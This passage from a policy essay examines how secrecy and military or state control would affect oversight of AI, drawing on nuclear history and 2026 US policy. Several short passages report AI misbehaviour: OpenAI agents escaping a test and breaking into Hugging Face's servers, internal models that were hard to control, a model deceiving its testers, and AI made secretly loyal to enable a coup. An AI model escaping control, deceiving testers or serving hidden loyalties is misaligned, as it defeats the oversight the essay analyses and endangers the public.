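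During the war this secrecy had a military purpose, because the existence of plutonium was a secret. That purpose was gone by the time the civilian commission took over in January 1947. On April 17 of that year, Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote to H. A. Fidler, an official at Oak Ridge, about documents that mentioned experiments on humans. He wanted none released that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and told Fidler to classify them as secret.

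President Clinton appointed an advisory committee in 1994 to investigate these and other experiments. In its 1995 report, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*, the committee concluded that the commission hid the injections "because of public relations and legal liability concerns" and evidently not for reasons directly related to national security. The secrecy also spread beyond deliberate experiments. In May 1947, declassification staff were applying the term "human experiment" even to routine checks on workers and accidental exposures, according to a note by Fidler that the Department of Energy cites. An Army colonel had to explain that only deliberate experiments needed to be secret.

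The plutonium injections troubled senior officials, who set requirements for future research on people, including consent. But the committee found that such rules were often not published or passed on to the experimenters who needed them, according to a summary by the American Institute of Physics. In July 1947 doctors in San Francisco injected another patient with plutonium.

A House subcommittee published an account of the experiments in 1986, but few people noticed until 1993, when Eileen Welsome, a reporter in Albuquerque, identified some of the patients by name. By then, secrecy had delayed accountability for more than 45 years, and nearly all the patients were dead.

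The Haywood memo is unusually good evidence of motive because an official wrote the motive down. It can't show how often officials classify documents for such motives. Presidential orders now forbid classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. But the officials who classify a document are the first to judge their own motives, and outsiders can rarely check that judgment because they haven't seen the document.

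### The Moynihan Commission

In 1994, Congress created the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997) to study the whole system of government secrecy. It is usually called the Moynihan Commission, after its chairman, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its members were hardly hostile to secrecy, since they included a former director of the CIA and a former head of the National Reconnaissance Office.

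The commission concluded that the government classified far too much and that this made real secrets less safe. Government Executive's *Panel* (1997) quotes its finding that federal secrets are "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret". Leaks had become "almost routine", so neither the public nor officials trusted the system. The commission recommended less secrecy overall so that officials could better protect the secrets that remained.

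Moynihan also described secrecy as a form of regulation. Ordinary rules govern how people behave, so governments publish them, while secrecy rules control what people may know. The AI review framework oddly combines the two, because it sets rules for how companies release their products but the public may not read it.

The commission's main proposal was a law to govern classification, which had mostly rested on presidential orders. Members of both parties introduced one, the Government Secrecy Act, but it did not pass. *Managing Secrecy*, which Relyea wrote for the Congressional Research Service, follows the bill's progress. Twenty years later, a former adviser to the commission told Congress that most of its recommendations had "never happened", in testimony posted on Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog. Without such a law, presidents can still decide most classification policy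 by themselves. The main exception is nuclear information, because Congress defined restricted data by statute.

### Who can see the tests of AI models

Under the June 2026 executive order, a classified test of hacking ability determines which AI models the government asks to review. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts one reason for this secrecy, that a published test would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the order gives anyone else almost no way to check the government's work. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

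| | The threshold | A model's results | The review framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partner agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Participating developers | Perhaps, if staff have clearances | Presumably their own | Selected companies have seen it |
| Congress | No report required | No report required | Had not seen it by September |
| GAO | No role in the order | No role in the order | No role in the order |
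| Public | No | No | No |

An executive order cannot repeal the Freedom of Information Act, so Hickok overstates the problem when she says nobody can use freedom of information requests. Congress also keeps its existing powers. The intelligence committees can ask the NSA about its tests, and a committee can ask the GAO for an audit. But the committees have to know what to ask for, and an agency can delay its answer until several new models have come out.

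The lawsuit over the framework shows how weak the Act is against a claim of national security. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a White House official said in August, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The group said it wanted only unclassified material, such as the text of the framework and the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get new models early. In September the government released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

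On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records on its AI framework, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). An index of the records lists the framework, dated July 31, and a draft executive order, which is the only listed record of the government's legal authority. The other 28 are emails and a letter telling AI companies which partners may have early access. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

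In withholding the framework, the government relied partly on an exemption that covers only properly classified information. Either the official was wrong in August, or someone classified at least part of it later. Forlini (2026) reported that several companies had gone to Washington on August 4 to review a draft. No court had ruled on the government's reasons when Bot Mutiny reported on them in November, and some may be sound. The partner lists, for example, came from companies' confidential customer lists. But an outsider would need the partner lists to find out whether the White House was favoring its friends.

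The best evidence that security control has already reduced oversight of AI comes from a civilian agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center had published assessments of AI models, but days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told it to stop. The public lost information it used to have, whereas it had never seen the NSA's tests. Britain's AI Security Institute kept publishing its results after it too shifted toward security, so agencies can test for dangerous abilities without complete secrecy.

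Some specialists see more merit in the order. A staff member at IAPS, an AI policy research group, called the classified tests and closer cooperation with industry important steps toward managing risks from advanced models. Someone who thinks the government previously knew too little could reasonably agree, because the NSA can now learn things about a model's hacking ability that no outside researcher could safely test. The government now knows more about the companies, but the public is less able to judge the government.

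### Findings that are dangerous to publish

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). These findings are the strongest example so far of an AI result that should be kept secret. The companies told the US government before the announcement, restricted access to the findings, and will not publish their methods.

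The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software update cannot remove them. Organizations have to replace the affected encryption with newer standards that rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to finish in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. If they had published their methods in December, criminals and foreign governments could have attacked systems that still used the old encryption.

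The secrecy may not last, because two companies found such weaknesses separately and others could do the same. The statement says that "American labs are not the only research labs". GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret, but the Stanford researchers still found the same ideas.

Partial secrecy also caused confusion. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two official notices from December 2. In one, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while in the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Nobody named an algorithm, so bitcoin owners, for example, could not tell whether the mathematics behind their signatures was affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that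 the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

Some independent checking was still possible. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that, after a briefing from the Americans, Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The public had to trust this second opinion too, but it came from experts who had not made the discovery.

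In their statement, the companies describe restricting access themselves after consulting officials "on what to disclose and when", and they do not say that the findings are classified. The case therefore supports withholding dangerous details more than it supports new secrecy laws. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give its maker a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publish. Replacing encryption across the internet takes much longer, but the companies have set no date for publishing.

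### Protecting models from theft

No form of oversight works on a stolen AI model. The thief can remove its safeguards, outside evaluators cannot examine how it is used, and the Commerce Department cannot take it off the market the way it did with Anthropic's models in June. People who want AI tightly regulated therefore have a reason to want AI laboratories guarded more like military sites.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, describes what it would take to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The report lists 38 ways to steal them and defines five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most of the best-resourced operations by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought companies would need help from national security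 agencies to reach the highest level.

A company can keep a model's weights on an isolated computer and still publish test results, an account of accidents and the names of its outside evaluators. Arguments for military-grade security therefore support restricting access to the model much more strongly than they support reviewing it in secret.

In practice, protecting a model from theft is hard to separate completely from limiting oversight of it. Under strict security, fewer people can work with the model and each knows less about colleagues' work, so fewer employees can recognize a problem. Vetting can exclude foreign evaluators and critics whom officials distrust. An outside researcher who used to test a model over the internet might have to work inside the company's building, under its rules. These restrictions may be justified to prevent theft, but they increase the need for independent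 people inside the company.

### What the companies already keep secret

AI companies keep a great deal secret even without state involvement. In November 2026, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to control in tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that some staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. The government's pre-release review might never apply to those models.

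But it has recently become easier for outsiders to learn what AI companies keep secret. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the two groups used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how some 1,200 AI agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack, had coordinated. Outsiders learned far more about this failure in roughly six weeks than they have about the government's review framework in four months.

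In October, Anthropic went further by giving six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Those groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

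Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Examiners have more power, because a bank cannot refuse to admit them and their agency can order it to change, whereas METR depends on permission. But examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential, while METR can publish. The arrangements are only weeks old, and nobody yet knows how a company would respond to a report that threatened an important release.

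OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how company secrecy can affect employees. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 9, 2026) reported that the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

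Outsiders can't tell which side is right without seeing the messages. Even so, the three were able to contradict their employer in public. They wrote in a letter that they feared how the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If the information had been classified, sharing it with an evaluator who lacked a clearance could have been a crime, and the three might not have been able to tell a reporter their side.

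Premise 5 is therefore more plausible for AI now than it was when the companies let in hardly any outsiders. Classifying the companies' research now could end METR's public reports and turn a dispute over company policy into a criminal case. The public would lose much less information about the internal models, because the companies have published little about them.

### Keeping some scrutiny under classification

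If the government classifies AI research or testing, it can still let some independent people examine the work. Four arrangements could help, and most have been used in other secret programs.

Evaluators with security clearances are the most direct substitute for outside researchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps set the classified test and also decides which models meet the threshold, so nobody independent can catch its mistakes. It proposes that nonprofit research centers funded by the Defense Department test the models and report to the NSA, whose director would still make the decision. The centers would keep full records and report whether each model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it or produced inconclusive results. The estimated cost is roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million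 a year after that.

These centers would be independent of AI companies, which could not pay them, but less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four that the proposal suggests, and the NSA itself sponsors one of them, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A professional society might be freer to disagree with the government. In the 1980s, the American Physical Society's panel on missile defense had access to classified results and still published a conclusion that the Reagan administration disliked, although a security review delayed the report for months.

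The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after public comment. Published criteria would be useful even if the tests stayed secret. In 2021 the government's cybersecurity agency set up a partnership with large technology companies without clear membership rules, and its advisers later told it to explain how others could join.

Unclassified summaries have a mixed record, and an agency that writes its own can easily omit what embarrasses it. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) told Congress in July, three months after Haywood's memo, that its public report had to leave out important parts of the program, which it discussed with a joint committee instead. In its next report, the Commission wrote that it had tried to include enough for Congress and the public to judge its management "in general". The public did not learn of the plutonium injections from either report.

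Summaries by an outside auditor have done better. In 2018 the GAO published an unclassified report on secret tests of how vulnerable the Pentagon's weapons were to hacking. It named no weapons, but it revealed that testers had taken control of systems with fairly simple tools and that some officials had dismissed the results as unrealistic. The NSA's tests of AI models are similar enough that a comparable report on them seems possible.

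De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes how the government could report on its reviews of AI models while keeping the technical findings classified. It would publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and how long it took, and a prompt notice whenever it restricted one. She points out that export rules for encryption worked this way for decades, with public limits on key length and secret methods of assessment. AI has no measure as simple as key length. A limit on the computing used in training would be easy to publish, but developers can improve a model after training without crossing it, so De Mooy would use the limit only to decide which models need a closer look.

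Protected reporting channels let employees raise concerns without going to the press. Under a 1998 law, intelligence staff and contractors can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this channel to complain about President Trump's phone call to Ukraine's president. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld the complaint from Congress. The channel still worked because the inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and the public could read most of it within weeks. The following April, Trump dismissed the inspector general over his handling of the complaint.

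Staff at AI companies would need a reporting channel that clearly covers them, including those who see classified test results but never work for an intelligence agency. They would also need protection against losing their security clearances, because American courts rarely review decisions to revoke a clearance and staff without one could no longer do the work.

Expiry dates limit how long officials can avoid judgment. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Moynihan Commission proposed that information stay classified for only ten years unless an agency renewed it, and for no more than 30 years in most cases. Clinton had already ordered in 1995 that most historically valuable secrets become public automatically after 25 years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Summer 1997 Update* (1997) found that many agencies were openly defying the new requirements, yet the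 government was declassifying documents faster than ever. Presidents later postponed the order's first deadline from 2000 to the end of 2006.

Even ten years is far too long for AI, since companies release new models every few weeks or months. De Mooy also suggests giving the program an expiry date. If agencies repeatedly failed to report on their reviews, the program would end or return to Congress for renewal.

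An expiry date helps only if legislators know what they are renewing. The NSA collected Americans' telephone records in bulk under a section of the USA PATRIOT Act that had to be renewed every few years. Congress extended it in 2010 and 2011, when the public did not know about the collection and many members did not understand its scale. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

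## What military or centralized control does to AI oversight

A government can take charge of AI without classifying anything. It can put officials inside a company, direct its work mainly toward military uses, or replace the private laboratories with one of its own. The public might still learn a good deal about the work, but fewer outsiders would have the skill or standing to object, and the officials who ran the work might also decide whether it was safe. However, a state can order a dangerous project to stop, while outsiders can seldom force a private company to do so.

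### From embedded officials to a single project

Soft nationalization means an increase in state control over private AI companies without state ownership. Analysts who use the term expect the American government to add powers one at a time as its security concerns grow, and to seize companies only as a last resort. Many of these powers have precedents. Nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, and in 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives. For AI, the government might similarly place officials inside a laboratory, require its approval for the largest training runs, or veto certain buyers of a model.

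The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, describes the likely stages of state control over AI labs. The state first gets information through reporting rules and tests. It then sets conditions, such as limits on who may use a model with dangerous hacking skills. In the third stage, the military and intelligence agencies come to depend on the models and get secure facilities and priority access to chips. Outright nationalization follows only if these measures fail or a crisis strikes. On this account, American labs are becoming more like defense contractors, which are privately owned but closely tied to the government.

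Other proposals involve government ownership. R Street, a free-market research group in Washington, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and that Trump administration officials have talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about the government receiving shares or profits. Shares bring the government money, but they give it a say over safety only if they come with voting rights or special powers.

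The most centralized proposal is a single national project. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people (cited in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Such a project would be harder to create than the Manhattan Project because there was no atomic industry to take over in 1942, whereas some of today's AI laboratories belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion.

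### What a state can do that outsiders cannot

Stronger state control could make disclosure compulsory. An official with legal authority could require every developer to grant the kind of access that Anthropic gives METR voluntarily.

Some writers on the left want more state control of AI because they think competition for profit makes it unsafe. OpenAI reportedly did not learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers until Hugging Face contacted it, and these writers complain that the companies behind such incidents face no legal penalty. They want officials inside the laboratories with the power to halt dangerous work, or a public laboratory that does all the most advanced work under a charter to serve the public. Critics object that this would hand AI to President Trump. The writers reply that he already controls much of it through contracts and executive orders, so the choice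 is whether democratic institutions will share that control. This is a fair description of 2026, but it does not show that nationalization would create those institutions, and it might instead give a president who already has informal control formal control as well.

Public ownership could also make the state less willing to stop AI development. If dividends from AI companies paid for social programs, the government would lose money whenever it slowed AI down. Some of the same left-wing writers worry about this, and free-market critics make a similar point. R Street quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the interests of the existing companies.

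Merging companies' AI work into a single project could reduce the race between them, in which each has a reason to cut corners before its competitors do. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this but doubts the effect would be large. Teams within one project can also compete, and regulation could slow several companies at once. Rival companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

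Forethought is unsure whether a single project would prevent theft better than several. It would have more government help and fewer security systems to defend, but it would also attract more serious attacks. Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. This is a strong point if the projects' models are similar, because a thief needs to steal only one.

States can also negotiate with each other in ways that companies cannot. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate others through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, by cyberattack or even strikes on data centers. To keep this threat from causing a war, governments would tell each other what would provoke a response, place data centers far from cities and let rivals learn what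 happens inside them. They would also track advanced chips to keep them from terrorists.

Only governments could make most of these arrangements. But the proposal also gives a reason not to pursue a national project to win the race, because an open attempt at dominance would invite the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

### Fewer independent centers of power

Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging the Western AI projects would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. When several companies have similar models, each employs people who can recognize misconduct at the others and have a reason to expose it. A merger would remove that check. Without competitors, the combined project could also keep its best models for itself.

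Coups have traditionally needed many helpers, and they can fail when soldiers or civil servants refuse to obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power without these helpers if AI systems did their work. If one project controlled advanced AI development, its leaders might make the systems secretly loyal to themselves, and few outsiders would have the expertise to discover it.

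Defenders of a single project can reply that the law could limit its powers, require it to publish risk assessments and let many companies sell access to its models. Forethought answers that leaders could later cancel these safeguards, whereas rival companies would still exist after a president changed his mind. This answer is weaker if one private company is about to pull far ahead of the others, because power would then become concentrated anyway. In that case, a project accountable to a legislature might be safer than one accountable to shareholders.

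R Street objects even to small government stakes in AI companies. The Trump administration has used its special powers over U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois, and R Street fears that officials would put similar pressure on AI companies over what their models tell people. The steel case shows that a stake can bring influence, although saving jobs is very different from censorship. R Street would rely on general regulation and taxes, which would preserve competition. But it also counts licensing among the harms of nationalization, so it is unclear how its approach would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

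### The Atomic Energy Commission judged its own work

After 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to promote private nuclear power while also licensing the reactors and judging their safety. It also continued to make nuclear weapons. The joint congressional committee that supervised it was an enthusiastic supporter of nuclear power.

In 1957 the commission published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. Researchers updated the estimate in 1964 and 1965 for larger reactors, raising the possible death toll to about 45,000. The commission did not publish the new results. It could argue that readers might mistake an extremely unlikely event for a forecast, because the estimate assumed that nearly every safeguard had failed. But the public could not weigh that argument until 1973, when critics used the Freedom of Information Act to get the papers released. Public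 hearings in 1972 and 1973 also revealed that some of the commission's own researchers doubted its rules for cooling a reactor in an emergency.

In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to a separate agency that was later absorbed into the Department of Energy. One reason for the split was concern about the conflict of interest. Another was that the oil crisis had led Presidents Nixon and Ford to want a single agency for energy research.

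The split left the weapons plants without an independent regulator, which allows a rough comparison with commercial reactors. During the 1980s the public learned that plants such as Fernald in Ohio and Rocky Flats in Colorado had contaminated their surroundings. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to advise on safety at the weapons sites, but gave it no power to issue orders. FBI agents raided Rocky Flats the following year, and the company that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. The weapons plants were older than most power stations and did different work, so poor oversight was not the only reason for their worse record. Still, the government allowed conditions there that it was unlikely to have accepted at a commercial reactor.

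Separating the two roles did not make the civilian regulator fully independent either. Much of its staff came from the old commission, and a presidential inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional attitude remained. An AI regulator created today might be even less independent, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* has strengthened the president's power to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies.

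### Control can cost expertise

Governments depend on AI companies because the companies employ most of the people who understand the technology. Johansen and Kruck (2025) explain in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that independent experts are more useful to the state when they can work as they like, but they may then refuse to build what it wants or let the technology reach a rival. Tighter control reduces those risks but also makes the experts less useful.

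Johansen and Kruck identify four ways a government can handle this trade-off. It can issue voluntary guidelines, impose binding rules, develop technology jointly with companies, or build enough capacity of its own to do without them. They expect rapid technical change to favor voluntary guidelines, because officials cannot keep up. They expect intense rivalry between states to favor the government's own capacity. When both pressures are strong, they expect binding rules for private companies. They find that American policy on autonomous weapons has moved through all four approaches over several decades, because officials were dissatisfied with each in turn.

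Both pressures are strong in 2026, so the theory predicts strict rules for private laboratories sooner than a state laboratory. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows the drawback of control, since the armed forces gave up a leading model.

China faces the same trade-off, although its government has far more power over companies. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing prefers "state steering" through planning, permits and access to computing power, because a nationalized laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, since leading physicists worked productively under Army control, but they did so during a war against Nazi Germany, and many resisted military control after the war.

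If the researchers who left a state AI project included those most worried about safety, the project would lose the staff best able to recognize a danger. People who want AI slowed down would then have less reason to welcome a state project that worked badly. Johansen and Kruck are also concerned with the state's control over experts, which is different from the public's control over the state. A government could have complete control over its experts and still leave outsiders with no influence.

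### A faster race and lower standards

Supporters of a national project often argue that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this for the sake of argument and concludes that such an advantage would make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. If the AI escaped control, it would threaten the country that built it, since by assumption it could defeat a superpower's army. Even if it stayed under control, a rushed, secret project in which the public had no say would give the people in charge enormous power at home.

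Katzke and Futerman describe this situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 1, and restraint while its rival races at 0. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 2*q* + 1, so restraint is better when *q* is above one half. Announcing a national project would lower the rival's estimate of *q*, while a reliable way for the countries to check on each other would raise it.

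A national project might also start a race. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. Forethought expects China would respond to a merged Western project by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the models.

AGI may not give a state a decisive advantage over its rivals. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, because the rival could use decoys and other countermeasures and the attacker could never test its plan realistically. If he is right, states have less reason to race or to fear that a rival will win. But Karl Mueller points out in another chapter that governments act on what they believe, so a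 mistaken fear of defeat could still lead to an attack.

Competition can also weaken safety standards at home. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) compare today's debate with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should estimate a risk and society, through its elected government, should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks, and a far lower target for designers. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have used the supposed race with China to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable and to promote unreliable systems for military use. They fear that lower military standards would spread to civilian systems, because civilian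 engineers sometimes adopt military standards.

Most of this criticism is about the arms-race argument, and it applies to private companies as much as to the military. The Pentagon has had a formal system safety standard for decades, and a military that enforced it could be stricter about AI than a company in a hurry to sell. But Starr also observed that military organizations, like autocracies, tend to set standards that protect the institution more than the individual.

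Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, adds that the advantage gained by lowering standards may not last. He cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Such comparisons cover models outsiders can test, so they may miss a larger lead in models that companies keep private.

### What foreign inspectors could check

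The way a state organizes AI also affects whether other countries can check its promises. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared two dozen military technologies and found that two properties matter most. One is how easily an observer can tell military and civilian uses apart. The other is how widely a country uses the technology across its armed forces and economy, because inspecting a widely used technology may reveal many unrelated secrets.

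| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Later long-range missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships: observers can often check from outside |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel: close inspection is necessary but tolerable | Satellites, AI: close inspection is necessary but too revealing |

Between 1978 and 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union failed three times to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. Inspections might have settled doubts about what a spacecraft was for, but they would have exposed other military and commercial secrets. Countries accept inspections of nuclear power plants partly because these inspections reveal little about their armed forces.

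Vaynman and Volpe put AI among the hardest cases for arms control. To learn what a model is for, an inspector might need to see its code and training data, and the same model could be in use at a bank and an air base. They therefore think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would fail.

Military control could make checking easier if it kept military AI separate from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe propose that armed forces use distinct hardware, isolated networks or technical markers that observers could recognize. The superpowers did something similar with rockets. They moved their nuclear missiles into underground silos and kept launching civilian rockets from above-ground pads, which made the two much easier to tell apart. Leading states and companies could agree on similar standards for AI, an arrangement Vaynman and Volpe call an "AI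 cartel". This might help rival governments trust each other, but the cartel's members would have little reason to let in anyone else.

Trump's June memorandum on faster military adoption of AI gives China more reason to treat every American AI company as part of the armed forces. A single project that served both civilian and military users would be even harder to inspect. It would also invalidate Vaynman and Volpe's assumption that private companies will keep announcing their main advances where foreign governments can see them.

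Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI and to have little role in the economy. This might be true of a project built only to develop superintelligence, but it is less true of today's leading companies, which develop their most powerful models in the same organizations, and often the same data centers, that serve ordinary customers.

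### Three arrangements compared

If a new model deceives its testers and an employee believes that managers are ignoring the evidence, the outcome depends on who controls the laboratory.

If private laboratories work under a civilian regulator, an employee can take concerns to the regulator, which has the legal power to inspect the model and delay its release. Outside evaluators can repeat the tests, and rival companies have a reason to check whether their own models do the same. The company can appeal to a court, which may take months. It may also lobby the regulator or hire away its staff. Eventually the public can read why the regulator acted or failed to act.

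If laboratories work under a security agency, an employee can report concerns to an inspector general or to cleared officials. The agency can stop a release within days, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June. But the agency's experts may care more about hacking and theft than about deception, and fewer outsiders can tell them what they have missed. If the agency also wants to use the model, it has a reason to accept the laboratory managers' account.

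If there is only one state project, its employees report to government officials, and there is no rival laboratory to ask for a second opinion. The president can halt the work with a single order but may have promised to finish it before China does. If the project continues and something goes wrong, the government will be investigating its own project.

| | Private laboratories, civilian regulator | Private laboratories, security agencies | One state project |
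|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the work? | The regulator, evaluators and, through published reports, the public | Cleared officials and some legislators | Project staff, cleared officials and some legislators |
| Who can judge it independently? | Evaluators, universities and rival companies | Agency experts, and a few outsiders with clearances | Almost no one outside the project |
| Who can stop it? | The regulator or a court, perhaps slowly | The agency or the president, quickly | The president or the project's head, quickly |
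| Who answers for a failure? | The company in court and the regulator before Congress | Companies and officials, often in closed hearings | The government, which also holds the evidence |

The first arrangement does best on every question except speed, but that depends on a regulator with enough expertise and legal power, which the United States did not have in December 2026. A weak regulator that relied on the companies for its information might see less than the NSA does now and be unable to stop anything. The assessment of the other two arrangements depends on secrecy, which is likely but not inevitable. A state project run as openly as NASA would let outsiders see much more, although they would still have no rival laboratory to compare with it.

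A government could also have security agencies protect AI models from theft while a separate civilian regulator decides whether the models are safe and publishes its reasons. Congress did something similar for nuclear power in 1974, but never gave the weapons plants a regulator with the same powers.
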